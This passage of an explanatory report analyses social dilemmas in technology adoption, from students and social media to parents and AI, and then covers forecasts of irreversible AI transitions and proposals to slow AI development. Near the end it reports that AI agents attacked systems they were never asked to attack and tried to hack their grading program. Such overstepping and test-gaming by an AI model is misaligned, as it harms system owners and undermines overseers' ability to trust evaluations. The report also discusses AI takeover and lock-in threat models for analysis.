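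Students' answers also depended on the kind of exit they were asked about. With no money at stake, only 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without the platform, compared with the 60% who chose the joint exit. A student may welcome four weeks without TikTok on campus and still not want it abolished. Among Instagram users, the share rose from 46% for the joint exit to 57% for a world without the platform.

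### Parents who would rather nobody used AI

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, looked for similar pressure among parents of teenagers. They asked 993 American parents how much they would pay for a three-month premium subscription, worth $60, to a leading AI model for their child's schoolwork. Each parent answered four times, assuming in turn that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One in a hundred participants would receive either the subscription or money, depending on their answer for the percentage closest to the true one.

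The average amount rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of use by other teenagers. From 20% to 80% use, it rose by about $11, or more than 60%. A second experiment, with 999 parents from the United States, Britain and Canada, gave a similar result.

All the parents in the first experiment read that AI improves students' performance in writing and language while they use it. Half of them, chosen at random, also read a warning about a field experiment in which high school students who had used AI scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when later tested without it. On average, parents who read the warning came to expect that AI would harm students' skills, while the others still expected a benefit. But the parents who read the warning offered as much for the subscription as before, and their offers rose just as steeply with other teenagers' use.

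The warning did change what parents wanted for everyone. Of the parents who had read it, 57% said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the others. A parent can consistently favor a ban while letting her own child use AI. She may think that AI will harm her child's reasoning in the long run, but also that a child without it will get worse marks this year. Refusing AI on her own would protect only her child's reasoning, whereas a ban would also protect the marks.

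The PNAS version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026), describes a technology that can spread even if most adopters would prefer a collective ban. In the first experiment, a majority of parents preferred a ban only after reading the warning. Their preference had no price attached, so unlike the students' choices about TikTok, it doesn't measure how much they would give up to get a ban. The offers also don't measure how much a child would lose by having no AI at all, because the free version was available anyway.

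The warning reduced demand somewhat more in the second experiment, when the researchers left out the sentence about AI's immediate benefits, so parents may be less indifferent to long-term risk than the first experiment suggests. The results also exclude about half of the people who began, because they failed a question about how the payment worked and could not continue.

#### Pressure or information?

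Parents might offer more for AI when other teenagers use it because they infer that it is good. Economists call this social learning, and it would make the rise in demand much less troubling. Bursztyn and colleagues reasoned that parents who learned this way would become less willing to ban AI as its use spread.

In a third experiment, 200 parents said whether they would support a ban if 20% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI, with each parent considering only one of the two figures. Support was about the same in both groups. But with only about 100 parents in each group, the margin of error is around 14 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a change as large as the one the warning produced.

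A fourth experiment, with 674 parents, is more convincing. The researchers told some parents that 40% of teenagers used AI and others that 80% did. Both figures were real results from different samples in their earlier surveys. The higher figure raised parents' estimates of how many teenagers used AI but made no clear difference to how good they thought it was or whether they wanted a ban. It also did not make them think AI skills mattered more, and they rated critical thinking as even more important.

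These tests make social learning an unlikely explanation for most of the effect. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that parents gave rising amounts because they saw all four shares on one screen and thought the researchers expected the answers to differ. Parents in the third and fourth experiments each considered a single share, so they had no series of answers to adjust. Asking each parent for an offer at only one share would test this second explanation directly.

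Parents who favoured a ban but let their child use AI gave various reasons for allowing it. The most common kind was the risk of falling behind, which about 20% mentioned.

### Models of AI use as a social dilemma

Several models from 2026 also conclude that people may use AI in ways that leave them collectively worse off, but for different reasons. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) starts from the risk that AI models deteriorate when developers train them on the output of earlier models. In the paper's model, two people produce something together, such as a report, and share the benefit equally. Each person can do their own part, leave it to AI or do nothing.

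Human work adds b to the joint result and takes effort ch. Using AI takes less effort, ca, and adds b − m·x, where x is the share of people using AI and m is the strength of model collapse. In one example, b = 4.5, ch = 2, ca = 1.5 and m = 2. Without AI, everyone works and gets 2.5. The first person to use AI saves 0.5 in effort without changing the quality of the work.

As more people switch to AI, its output gets worse. People stop switching when half of them use AI, because each user's work is then worth 1 less than human work. The user bears half of that loss, which cancels out her saving of 0.5, and her partner bears the other half. Everyone ends up with 2.25, less than before AI arrived. Baumann and colleagues prove a general theorem that if people would have done a task without AI, and some of them still do it themselves after AI arrives, then AI has made the population worse off.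 This is because the loss in quality is always twice the saving in effort at the point where people stop switching.

AI can also make people better off in the same model. If m is only 0.4, everybody uses AI and gets 2.6. Whether AI helps therefore depends on m, which is assumed in these examples. For work that nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing recordings, AI brings a gain even when model collapse is strong. Developers can limit the damage by filtering their training data or keeping an older model available.

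In this model, the gain from using AI falls from 0.5 to zero as more people use it, so the pressure to join does not grow. The parents' offers, by contrast, rose with other teenagers' use. Their behaviour is evidence of a race for relative position, but it is not evidence for or against model collapse.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, attribute the loss to people learning less. A doctor who works through a hard case learns something about her patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. If AI gives her a good answer about the patient, she makes less effort and the profession learns less. The AI draws on the same shared knowledge, so its advice eventually gets worse too. More accurate advice can therefore raise welfare up to a point and then lower it. If the advice becomes accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply, general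 knowledge may eventually disappear.

That last condition is doubtful. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that professional norms, curiosity and institutional duties may keep people working things out for themselves. How far doctors or programmers reduce their own effort has to be measured, and it probably differs between a hospital that reviews difficult cases and one that only counts patients.

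*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes the situation closest to the parents'. People can check what AI produces or pass it on unchecked, and those who pass it on get more done. Hila treats this choice as a social dilemma. In "delegation lock-in", careful users stop checking because they can't keep pace with a careless majority.

Hila expects a small group, though, to face a coordination game, in which each member prefers to follow whatever standard the others follow. Four colleagues writing a report could then agree to disclose and check their use of AI, and none would want to break the agreement. Hila assumes the order of the payoffs in both games, so whether a real workplace resembles either game still needs to be tested.

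Too little use of AI can also be a collective problem. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports that people in a negotiation were reluctant to let AI act for them, although doing so benefited the people they negotiated with. It calls this a social dilemma of adoption, but it attributes the reluctance to a wish to stay in control and says that people who delegated would have gained too, so this is not a social dilemma in the sense used here. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a more familiar kind of social dilemma among firms, in which each firm saves money by replacing workers while its rivals bear most of the lost demand.

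### What a chatbot is worth to its users

The largest estimate of AI's dollar value to American users comes from Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a random amount between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted at each amount, they estimated an average value of $124.50 per user per month. With 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in mid-2025.

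The median was about $11 a month, so a minority of users account for most of the total. Another 12% refused even $500, and capping their valuations at that amount probably makes the average too low. The choices were hypothetical, so people may have misjudged how much they would miss access, although the same error in both years would matter less for the trend.

The more basic limitation is that the question covered only a person's own access. The answer therefore measures individual surplus, which equals product market surplus plus non-user harm. The average answer of $124.50 a month is compatible with chatbots making users either better or worse off overall. If people without AI suffer no harm from others' use, the average user is $124.50 a month better off because chatbots exist. If going without while others use AI makes a person $150 a month worse off, the average user is $25.50 a month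 worse off because chatbots exist.

Harm to non-users also makes the estimate larger. Suppose employers begin to expect the output of someone who uses AI. A worker who was content to do without it will now want a large payment to give it up, and the measured surplus will rise even if chatbots are no better than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the growth since 2025 is unsurprising given how much the models have improved. Better models are probably the main reason, but we can't separate their effect from growing pressure to use AI with these figures. People who used AI at work valued it more, which we would expect under either explanation.

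None of this is evidence that chatbots are a trap. The most common use in the survey was looking for information, and a person who looks things up with AI does little obvious harm to a neighbour who doesn't. In that respect chatbots are more like map apps than like Instagram. Harm to people who don't use AI is more likely in schoolwork and competitive jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they left out effects on others and did not do a full welfare analysis. A researcher could test for a trap by also asking what people would want if everyone in their workplace or school lost access for the same month.

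### People who try to limit their use

Many people already try to use less AI. In June 2026 the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 British adults for King's College London and the research programme RAi UK, which published the results as *AI: the growing UK pushback*. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 42% of respondents deliberately limited their use of AI, and 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to it.

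The 42% include people who are positive about AI, and most of their reasons have little to do with a trap. Tothemaonline's *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of the results, lists privacy, security and compliance as the most common reason (29%), followed by a preference for one's usual way of working (22%). The first concern might disappear if AI companies handled data better, while the preference for familiar ways of working comes from habit and the effort of switching.

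One respondent did describe something like the students' position on Instagram. The student newspaper Roar News quotes a comment that ends "although I use it every day I really wish it wasn’t a thing". One remark doesn't show how common that feeling is. Researchers could find out by asking users whether they would prefer a world without AI, as Bursztyn and colleagues did for social media.

The 70% figure is also easy to misread because it doesn't separate minor annoyances from serious problems. A person may encounter AI in a search engine's summaries, a company's helpline chatbot, or her employer's quota for using AI. She can scroll past the summaries with almost no effort. The helpline is a bigger problem if no human answers the phone, and she may lose pay if she doesn't meet the quota. Someone who finds all three hard to avoid gives the same answer as someone who is annoyed only by the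 summaries.

Paris (2026) argues in the opinion piece *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* that AI will not become ubiquitous if enough people decline to use it. Refusal could work in a coordination failure like world B, but not in a social dilemma. A parent who keeps her son off AI helps other families slightly, but those families still have a reason to use it. Paris also mentions the difficulty of refusing a feature that a company has built into email or search and made hard to turn off. Refusal has little effect there unless users are willing to leave the whole service.

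### When the old service closes

A person can stay out of a new arrangement only while somebody still provides the old one. On 30 December 2025 the postal company PostNord delivered its last letter in Denmark, ending a state service that had begun in 1624. The number of letters had fallen by more than 90% since 2000, partly because the government sends its letters electronically to everyone without an exemption.

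Much of the cost of a delivery round is the same however many letters the postman carries. If a round costs 100, each letter has to bring in 0.50 when there are 200 letters, and 5 when there are only 20. Everyone who switches to email therefore makes the post more expensive for those who have not, even without intending any harm. More people then leave because of the higher prices, until the company closes the service.

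Danes can still send letters through a private company, Dao, but they have to take them to a shop or pay for collection. If Dao stopped delivering letters, the law would require the government to find another carrier. Denmark has protected people's ability to send letters, but not the old price or street postboxes.

English railway passengers kept more of their old service. In 2023 train companies proposed to close nearly all their ticket offices, which by then sold only about 12% of tickets. A public consultation received about 750,000 responses, and in October the government told the companies to drop the plan. Ticket offices are probably worth more to passengers than their share of sales suggests, because someone who normally buys online may still want one when her phone fails or her journey is complicated. But the number of responses probably exaggerates that value, since people content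 with the closures had little reason to write in.

Cash stays usable only if people can get it and shops accept it. Under British rules in force since September 2024, before closing a branch, large banks must check whether people nearby will still be able to withdraw and deposit cash, and must fill any significant gap. But British shops are free to refuse cash. Sweden's 2026 law on shops addresses acceptance. For public services, a 2024 law in the Brussels region requires authorities that put a procedure online to remain reachable at a counter, by telephone and by post.

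Such laws reduce non-user harm without stopping anyone from adopting the new arrangement, but taxpayers or other customers pay for a service that fewer and fewer people use. Keeping a few staffed counters may be well worth the cost when the remaining users cannot use a website. The case is weaker when they could easily switch but prefer not to.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

Australia has tried a joint exit from social media for children. Since 10 December 2025, the main platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents are not fined. The law sets one date for the whole age group, as Sweden did for its drivers. It also provides enforcement, which matters if each child would otherwise want to return.

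In January 2026 the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, more than two for each of Australia's roughly two million people aged 10 to 15. This count doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, because some of the accounts may have been unused or duplicates, and children can open new accounts with a false age or watch many videos without an account. The regulator acknowledged that some children under 16 still had active accounts.

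The rule helps the children who obey it only if few others evade it. The students' average prices for TikTok illustrate this roughly, if we assume that payoffs change evenly with the share of others using it. When everybody uses TikTok, each person gets −24. A person who stays off it gets −79 times the share who still use it, so she is better off than with no rule only if that share is below about 30%. If half of her classmates evade the rule, she gets about −40. The children who evade it do best, because they keep the app and face less pressure than when everybody used it.

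The true figure could be quite different, since Australian teenagers are not American college students. But the illustration shows why an average effect on all children could mislead. Researchers would have to follow children who obeyed and children who did not as separate groups, and record how many of their friends had stayed on.

Researchers could also use the age limit to compare children just under 16 with those just over it, who are alike except that the older ones may have accounts. This would be a good way to measure what a child loses or gains by being off social media while slightly older friends are on it. It would not measure the benefit of a joint exit, because the two groups often sit in the same classroom. To measure that, researchers would need to compare whole year groups, for example with those who reached the same age before the law or in a country without one.

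## Forecasts and arguments: transitions to advanced AI that may not be reversible

No society has ever handed most of its work to AI, so the case that such a transition might be irreversible rests on argument and projection. Earlier evidence can show that some of the mechanisms in the argument are real, but not how strong they would be.

Many writers on advanced AI use "lock-in" more broadly than economists do. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) says that a feature of the world becomes locked in when most of the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run disappears. By that definition, a regime can be locked in even if its rulers could change it tomorrow, as long as they almost certainly won't. Human extinction and a permanent guarantee of basic rights would also count as lock-in.

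### When nobody needs human work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their own societies without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people tolerably well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the larger reason is that economies and governments depend on human work. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Firms have to pay workers, whose spending then guides what other firms produce. If AI did the work for less, people would lose the income and, with it, much of their influence.

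Competition would drive the change. A firm that has people review every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and may eventually go out of business. Firms and workers will also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, so AI will replace those skills sooner. Culture has a network effect, because the more of public life people conduct through AI, the more a person misses by avoiding it. Some parts of public life may become as hard to take part in without AI as a court case is without a lawyer.

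The same reasoning applies to governments. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has to keep them educated and reasonably cooperative. States that depend on oil revenue have less need to listen to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by taxes on AI companies. Such a state might also not need human soldiers or police, who can refuse orders. Norway is an exception among oil producers, but it was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its workers heavily.

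Among firms, this is mostly a social dilemma, because each firm gains by automating whether or not its rivals do. The cultural part involves non-user harm. A small present-day example may be that parents offer to pay more for AI as more of the other teenagers use it. The loss of political influence does not fit any of the four mechanisms well. It most resembles losing an access right, because people would lose a claim on the state that came from being useful to it. Voters can press a legislature to restore an ordinary access right, but here they would lose the power to press for anything, so the change might be permanent.

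Governments could try to offset the harm done by markets, for example by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem, because people would depend for their spending power on a state that no longer depended on them. That danger is real but not certain. Pensioners depend on the state for much of their income, and politicians still work hard to win their votes. The comparison is imperfect, though, because pensioners live among workers who expect to need pensions themselves.

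In the milder version of the forecast, people grow richer than they are today while deciding less and less. Many might not mind, at least at first. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing either outcome.

### Systems that nobody can afford to switch off

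People may want to remove AI and find that they can't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this could happen. AI systems first write emails, then supervise departments, and later manage supply chains too large for any person to follow. Once they set the pace of business, a firm needs more AI just to keep up. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take back the work. Eventually nobody can shut the systems down without cutting off people's livelihoods, just as nobody can shut down a power grid without immense harm.

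This is path dependence in which going back gets harder over time. Better coordination would not solve it, because the shops would run out of food even if everyone agreed to stop using AI on the same morning. The situation resembles the version of world B in which neglect had ruined the old arrangement, so that even a unanimous return made people worse off. Armed forces add a separate problem, because a country that removed AI from its military while its rivals kept theirs would be at their mercy. It would therefore want its rivals to remove theirs too, and would want proof that they had.

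A society could depend on AI and still choose which systems to use and what those systems may decide. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this dependence to reliance on the power grid, but the comparison is less frightening than they intend, because governments set prices for grids their countries can't do without, inspect them and make their owners replace dangerous parts. The danger is greater if operators can't replace an AI system while it is running, or if nobody is left who can judge whether the replacement is better.

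An operator can guard against this by keeping staff who know how to run the service by hand and by making them practise. But that costs money every year and looks wasteful until something goes wrong. A firm under competitive pressure will be tempted to cut this spending, and its customers won't notice until they need the manual backup.

### Institutions that never change their minds

Finnveden and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which an institution pursues the same goals for millions of years. They argue that this would be feasible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They say much less about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

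The argument begins with storing the goals. The people who write a constitution die, and later readers disagree about what they meant. An AI system that understood a constitution as its founders did could judge new cases, and engineers could keep exact copies of the system indefinitely, because digital error correction prevents small mistakes from building up.

The institution's working AI systems must also stay loyal as they learn. Finnveden and colleagues suggest consulting a fresh copy of the original system before important decisions, or asking many copies and following the majority. If each of 11 copies has an independent 10% chance of having drifted from the original goals, the chance that six or more have drifted is about one in 3,400. But voting helps only if the copies drift independently. If the same new idea would persuade all of them, the majority will be wrong. A cautious institution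 could keep its systems away from such ideas, but this would stop progress in philosophy and perhaps in technology.

Finally, the institution has to survive. If it already dominates the world's economy and armies, it can store copies of itself in many places and watch for anyone building a rival.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, since a society willing to stagnate could avoid most sources of change. They put the probability that lasting a trillion years is feasible at 20% or more. They are least certain that the AI systems would stay loyal, because they cannot show that they have thought of every way an AI system's goals might drift. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the intended goals in the first place, so a ruler who tried this with present methods might create an institution that pursued something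 else. They point out that this would not necessarily return power to people, since an AI system with the wrong goals might keep it.

History is a poor guide to how long such a regime would last. Past regimes fell to invasion, rebellion, quarrels over succession and new ideas. Nazi Germany, which Hitler called a "Thousand-Year Reich", lasted 12 years. An AI-run institution would not age, but it is unclear how much that matters. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, whereas an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years. If Sandberg is right, a ruler would also have to remove the other threats to last much longer.

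Path dependence matters at the start of this route, because the result depends on who gains control first and what they want. After that, the institution relies on force. In an ordinary dictatorship, a coordination failure protects the ruler, because people who would rebel together are afraid to rebel alone. But a regime with enough obedient machines could survive even if everyone rebelled together.

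The same methods could also protect things that most people value. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that could be changed only through a few approved processes, such as elections or moral debate. Rival countries could jointly build AI systems to enforce a treaty they would not otherwise trust each other to keep.

### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

Leaders could make a regime permanent in stages. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years likely, then use the 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

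Whether leaders can keep power permanently depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first 10 years, 5% in the next 20, 2.5% in the next 40, and so on, with the risk halving each time the period doubles. Their chance of never losing power is then about 81%. If the risk instead stays at 10% in every period, they will eventually lose power, but they still have a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, which is more than 10,000 years.

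Many rulers have used a few secure years to entrench themselves further, but every old regime faced new dangers that its founders had not foreseen. MacAskill thinks AI could end this pattern by predicting threats, suppressing revolts and extending rulers' lives. Rulers might also design future beings to approve of the regime, so nobody would want to leave and no enforcement would be needed. He estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. He offers this as a judgement, and it is hard to see what present evidence could confirm it.

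This is path dependence in which each period's winners choose the conditions for the next. It resembles Ciccone's reform that creates its own majority, except that here very few people may gain. The process could become irreversible long before anyone has the technology for permanent control. A government might introduce wide surveillance for a good reason, such as stopping terrorists from using AI to make a bioweapon, and then find it just as useful against its opponents.

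### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that people hardly react in forecasts of gradual disempowerment. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of influence leads to further losses. Jedlička argues that losses would also provoke resistance, and that the forecasts leave out the social mechanisms that have shaped earlier technologies.

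People act on what they believe is happening, so a forecast can affect whether it comes true. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can ruin a sound one by withdrawing their money. A forecast can also alarm people enough that they prevent what it predicts. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology exists.

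AI may also lead to conflict. People who lose work to it may organise, and people whose incomes depend on it may organise against them. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. Film and television writers have already gone on strike for rules on AI. Feelings about AI may also divide people, as some become attached to AI companions and others resent having to follow instructions from machines.

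Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's tradition of employment protection might soften job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict a technology it dislikes. Jedlička thinks these institutional differences make a single worldwide path unlikely, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as global and permanent.

Kulveit and colleagues had already answered part of this. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence laws and opinion, while a state with AI police might stop a revolt before it grew. Jedlička thinks they treat conflict too briefly. The disagreement may be largely about timing. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so people can resist most effectively early on, but Kulveit and colleagues worry most about what happens later. Jedlička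 concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

The point about countries is stronger. If one country kept people in charge and prospered, others could see that it was possible. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system partly because they could see richer and happier people elsewhere. But military competition might still force such a country to copy its rivals. Some of Jedlička's history is also doubtful. He credits the Union's victory in the American Civil War with largely settling the country's railway gauge, but most southern railways did not convert until 1886, more than twenty years later.

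Jedlička leaves open the possibility of disempowerment. He allows that events might follow the forecasts for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. His argument is a reason to be less sure of any single path, but it includes no estimate of how likely the bad paths are.

### The case for slow change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set by people and organisations. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a safe way to shorten them. Narayanan and Kapoor made a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that where mistakes are dangerous, technologies come into use decades after they are invented. They count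 electricity as a "normal" technology too, so the term does not imply that AI will have small effects.

If they are right, there will be time to notice mistakes. Hospitals, for example, will not all hand their decisions to AI in the same year, so the cautious ones can learn from the others.

Figures on business use fit this view fairly well. Census Bureau survey figures reported in December 2026 show that a quarter of American businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a worldwide survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Deccan Herald's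 *AI adoption* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called the spread of AI surprisingly slow.

Profits, however, are a poor measure of change. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. Counts of users also do not measure how much those users have reorganised their work, as in Ercole's hospital model.

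Slow diffusion affects some of the routes much more than others. AI can't displace most workers, or become impossible to remove from the economy, until ordinary firms use it heavily. But a government that wanted AI to enforce its rule would need to automate only its army and police, and a handful of companies could speed up AI research by themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

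Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. So the disagreement depends partly on how much of AI research is open-ended and how long AI will remain bad at that part.

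Slow change may also be irreversible if nobody uses the extra time to act. The internet has spent thirty years moving to its new addressing system, and the kind of disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe is slow by definition.

### What waiting is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether people can undo a mistake. An organisation is considering an AI system that will bring a gain of 10 with probability 0.7 and a loss of 15 with probability 0.3. It can adopt the system now, or spend 2 on waiting until it knows whether the system would bring the gain or the loss, and adopt it only if it would bring the gain.

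| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 | 2.5 |
| Wait, then adopt only if it is good | 0.7 × 10 − 2 | 5 |
| Adopt now, and undo a bad adoption for a total loss of 3 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 | 6.1 |
| Wait while rivals adopt, losing a further 4 | 0.7 × 10 − 2 − 4 | 1 |

Adopting now is a good bet, worth 2.5 on average, but waiting is worth twice as much. The difference is called option value, and it comes from keeping a choice open until one knows more. If the organisation can cheaply undo a mistake, adopting now is worth 6.1, so it has no reason to wait. Adopting now with a way back, such as keeping staff who can still do the work by hand, is better than waiting as long as the way back costs less than 1.1.

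Competition reverses the decision. An organisation that waits alone gets 1, so it adopts now and gets 2.5. If all its rivals reason the same way, each gets 2.5, although each would get 5 if they all waited.

Waiting is valuable only if people use the delay to learn something. Suppose the delay has probability r of revealing whether the system is good, and that otherwise the organisation learns nothing and adopts anyway. Waiting is then worth 7r + 2.5(1 − r) − 2, or 0.5 + 4.5r, which is more than the 2.5 from adopting immediately only if r is above about 44%.

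Who bears the loss also matters. If the organisation would bear only 5 of the 15 and strangers would bear the rest, adopting now is worth 5.5 to it and waiting is worth 5, so it will adopt now even if it has no rivals.

### Proposals to slow AI development

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei's September essay went further and proposed slowing down. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each leading company, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits with their governments' help, and those governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

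Amodei was partly reacting to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. In the example's terms, r was low then and is much higher now.

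In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026), the law would let the government block models that failed independent safety tests, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Amodei still opposes a full pause because he thinks it is infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and believes that companies can build advanced AI safely.

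Anthropic has taken some of these steps alone. It now waits 14 days before a new frontier model may do research on future models, apart from safety work, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called that delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, a 90-day standstill would use up between a quarter and a half of the lead over China. The proposed wait would use up less of it, because other work could continue, but would do so again with each new generation of models. Google, meanwhile, released four new models between mid-October and 18 November.

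#### Objections from both sides

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, argued in September that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, that they themselves say their lead is growing, and that nothing prevents them from slowing down. He added that they have selfish reasons to do so, because they would be liable for a serious accident and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. He therefore suspected that they wanted rules that would hold back competitors. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his argument.

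If the two companies are as far ahead as Sacks says, they could both wait without losing much. But each would still have to trust the other, and antitrust law restricts agreements between leading competitors to hold back their products. Sacks urged them to agree while objecting to any exemption from that law. He is right to worry about cartels, since the one that unified the southern railways' gauge kept the gains for its members. Liability helps by making a company bear more of the harm it causes, but no company can pay damages that exceed its assets, as those from a catastrophe could.

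The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam had a different objection to the November plan. He argued that Amodei says a lot about keeping AI under control but nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. Rules that only companies with many lawyers can satisfy would also protect the companies that helped write them. This objection is serious for anyone concerned about lock-in, because an agency that can decide who may build advanced AI can itself be used to entrench power.

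Other critics think the plan is too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they would bind a company that wanted to evade them. He says such a company could write a risk report that met the letter of the law, and that companies have already given outside evaluators less access than they promised. Mint's *Anthropic warns humans could lose control of AI* reports that earlier in 2026 the AI researcher Gary Marcus dismissed Anthropic's talk of slowing down as "cost-free" rhetoric before its stock market listing. The later training delay had a modest cost.

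Getting other countries to join is harder still. Hendrycks and colleagues expect voluntary moratoria to fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger one, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed Amodei's September call, but that Trump rejected it and a Chinese state newspaper called it an attempt to hold China back.

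### Pledges that depend on others

A company that fears being the only one to wait can promise to wait on the condition that its rivals wait too. Whether it would keep that promise depends on what it could gain by breaking it. Let g be the extra benefit of adopting while a rival waits, such as customers won from the rival. With the earlier numbers, the payoffs to one of two companies are as follows.

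| | Rival waits | Rival adopts now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 5 | 1 |
| Company adopts now | 2.5 + g | 2.5 |

If g is below 2.5, this is a coordination failure, and a conditional pledge may be all the companies need. With g at zero, a company will wait even without a pledge if it thinks its rival is more than 37.5% likely to wait. If g is above 2.5, they face a social dilemma. For example, if the rival gains all of the 4 that a waiting company loses, adopting is worth 6.5 to the rival and waiting only 5. Both companies would sign the pledge but want to break it.

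A set date, like the one on which Swedish drivers changed sides, would help with the coordination failure but not with the dilemma. To address the dilemma, the companies need a way to catch cheating, which evaluators inside each company could provide if they had the access they were promised. A government could instead require everyone in its territory to wait, as Amodei proposes, but the requirement would not bind companies elsewhere.

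Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. Someone who opposes a pause only because rivals would continue should say yes, while someone who thinks the benefits of AI are too great to postpone should say no. If enough companies and governments publicly said yes, each would have less reason to fear pausing alone. But such statements are easy to make, and anyone who is sure that China will refuse can safely promise to pause if China does.

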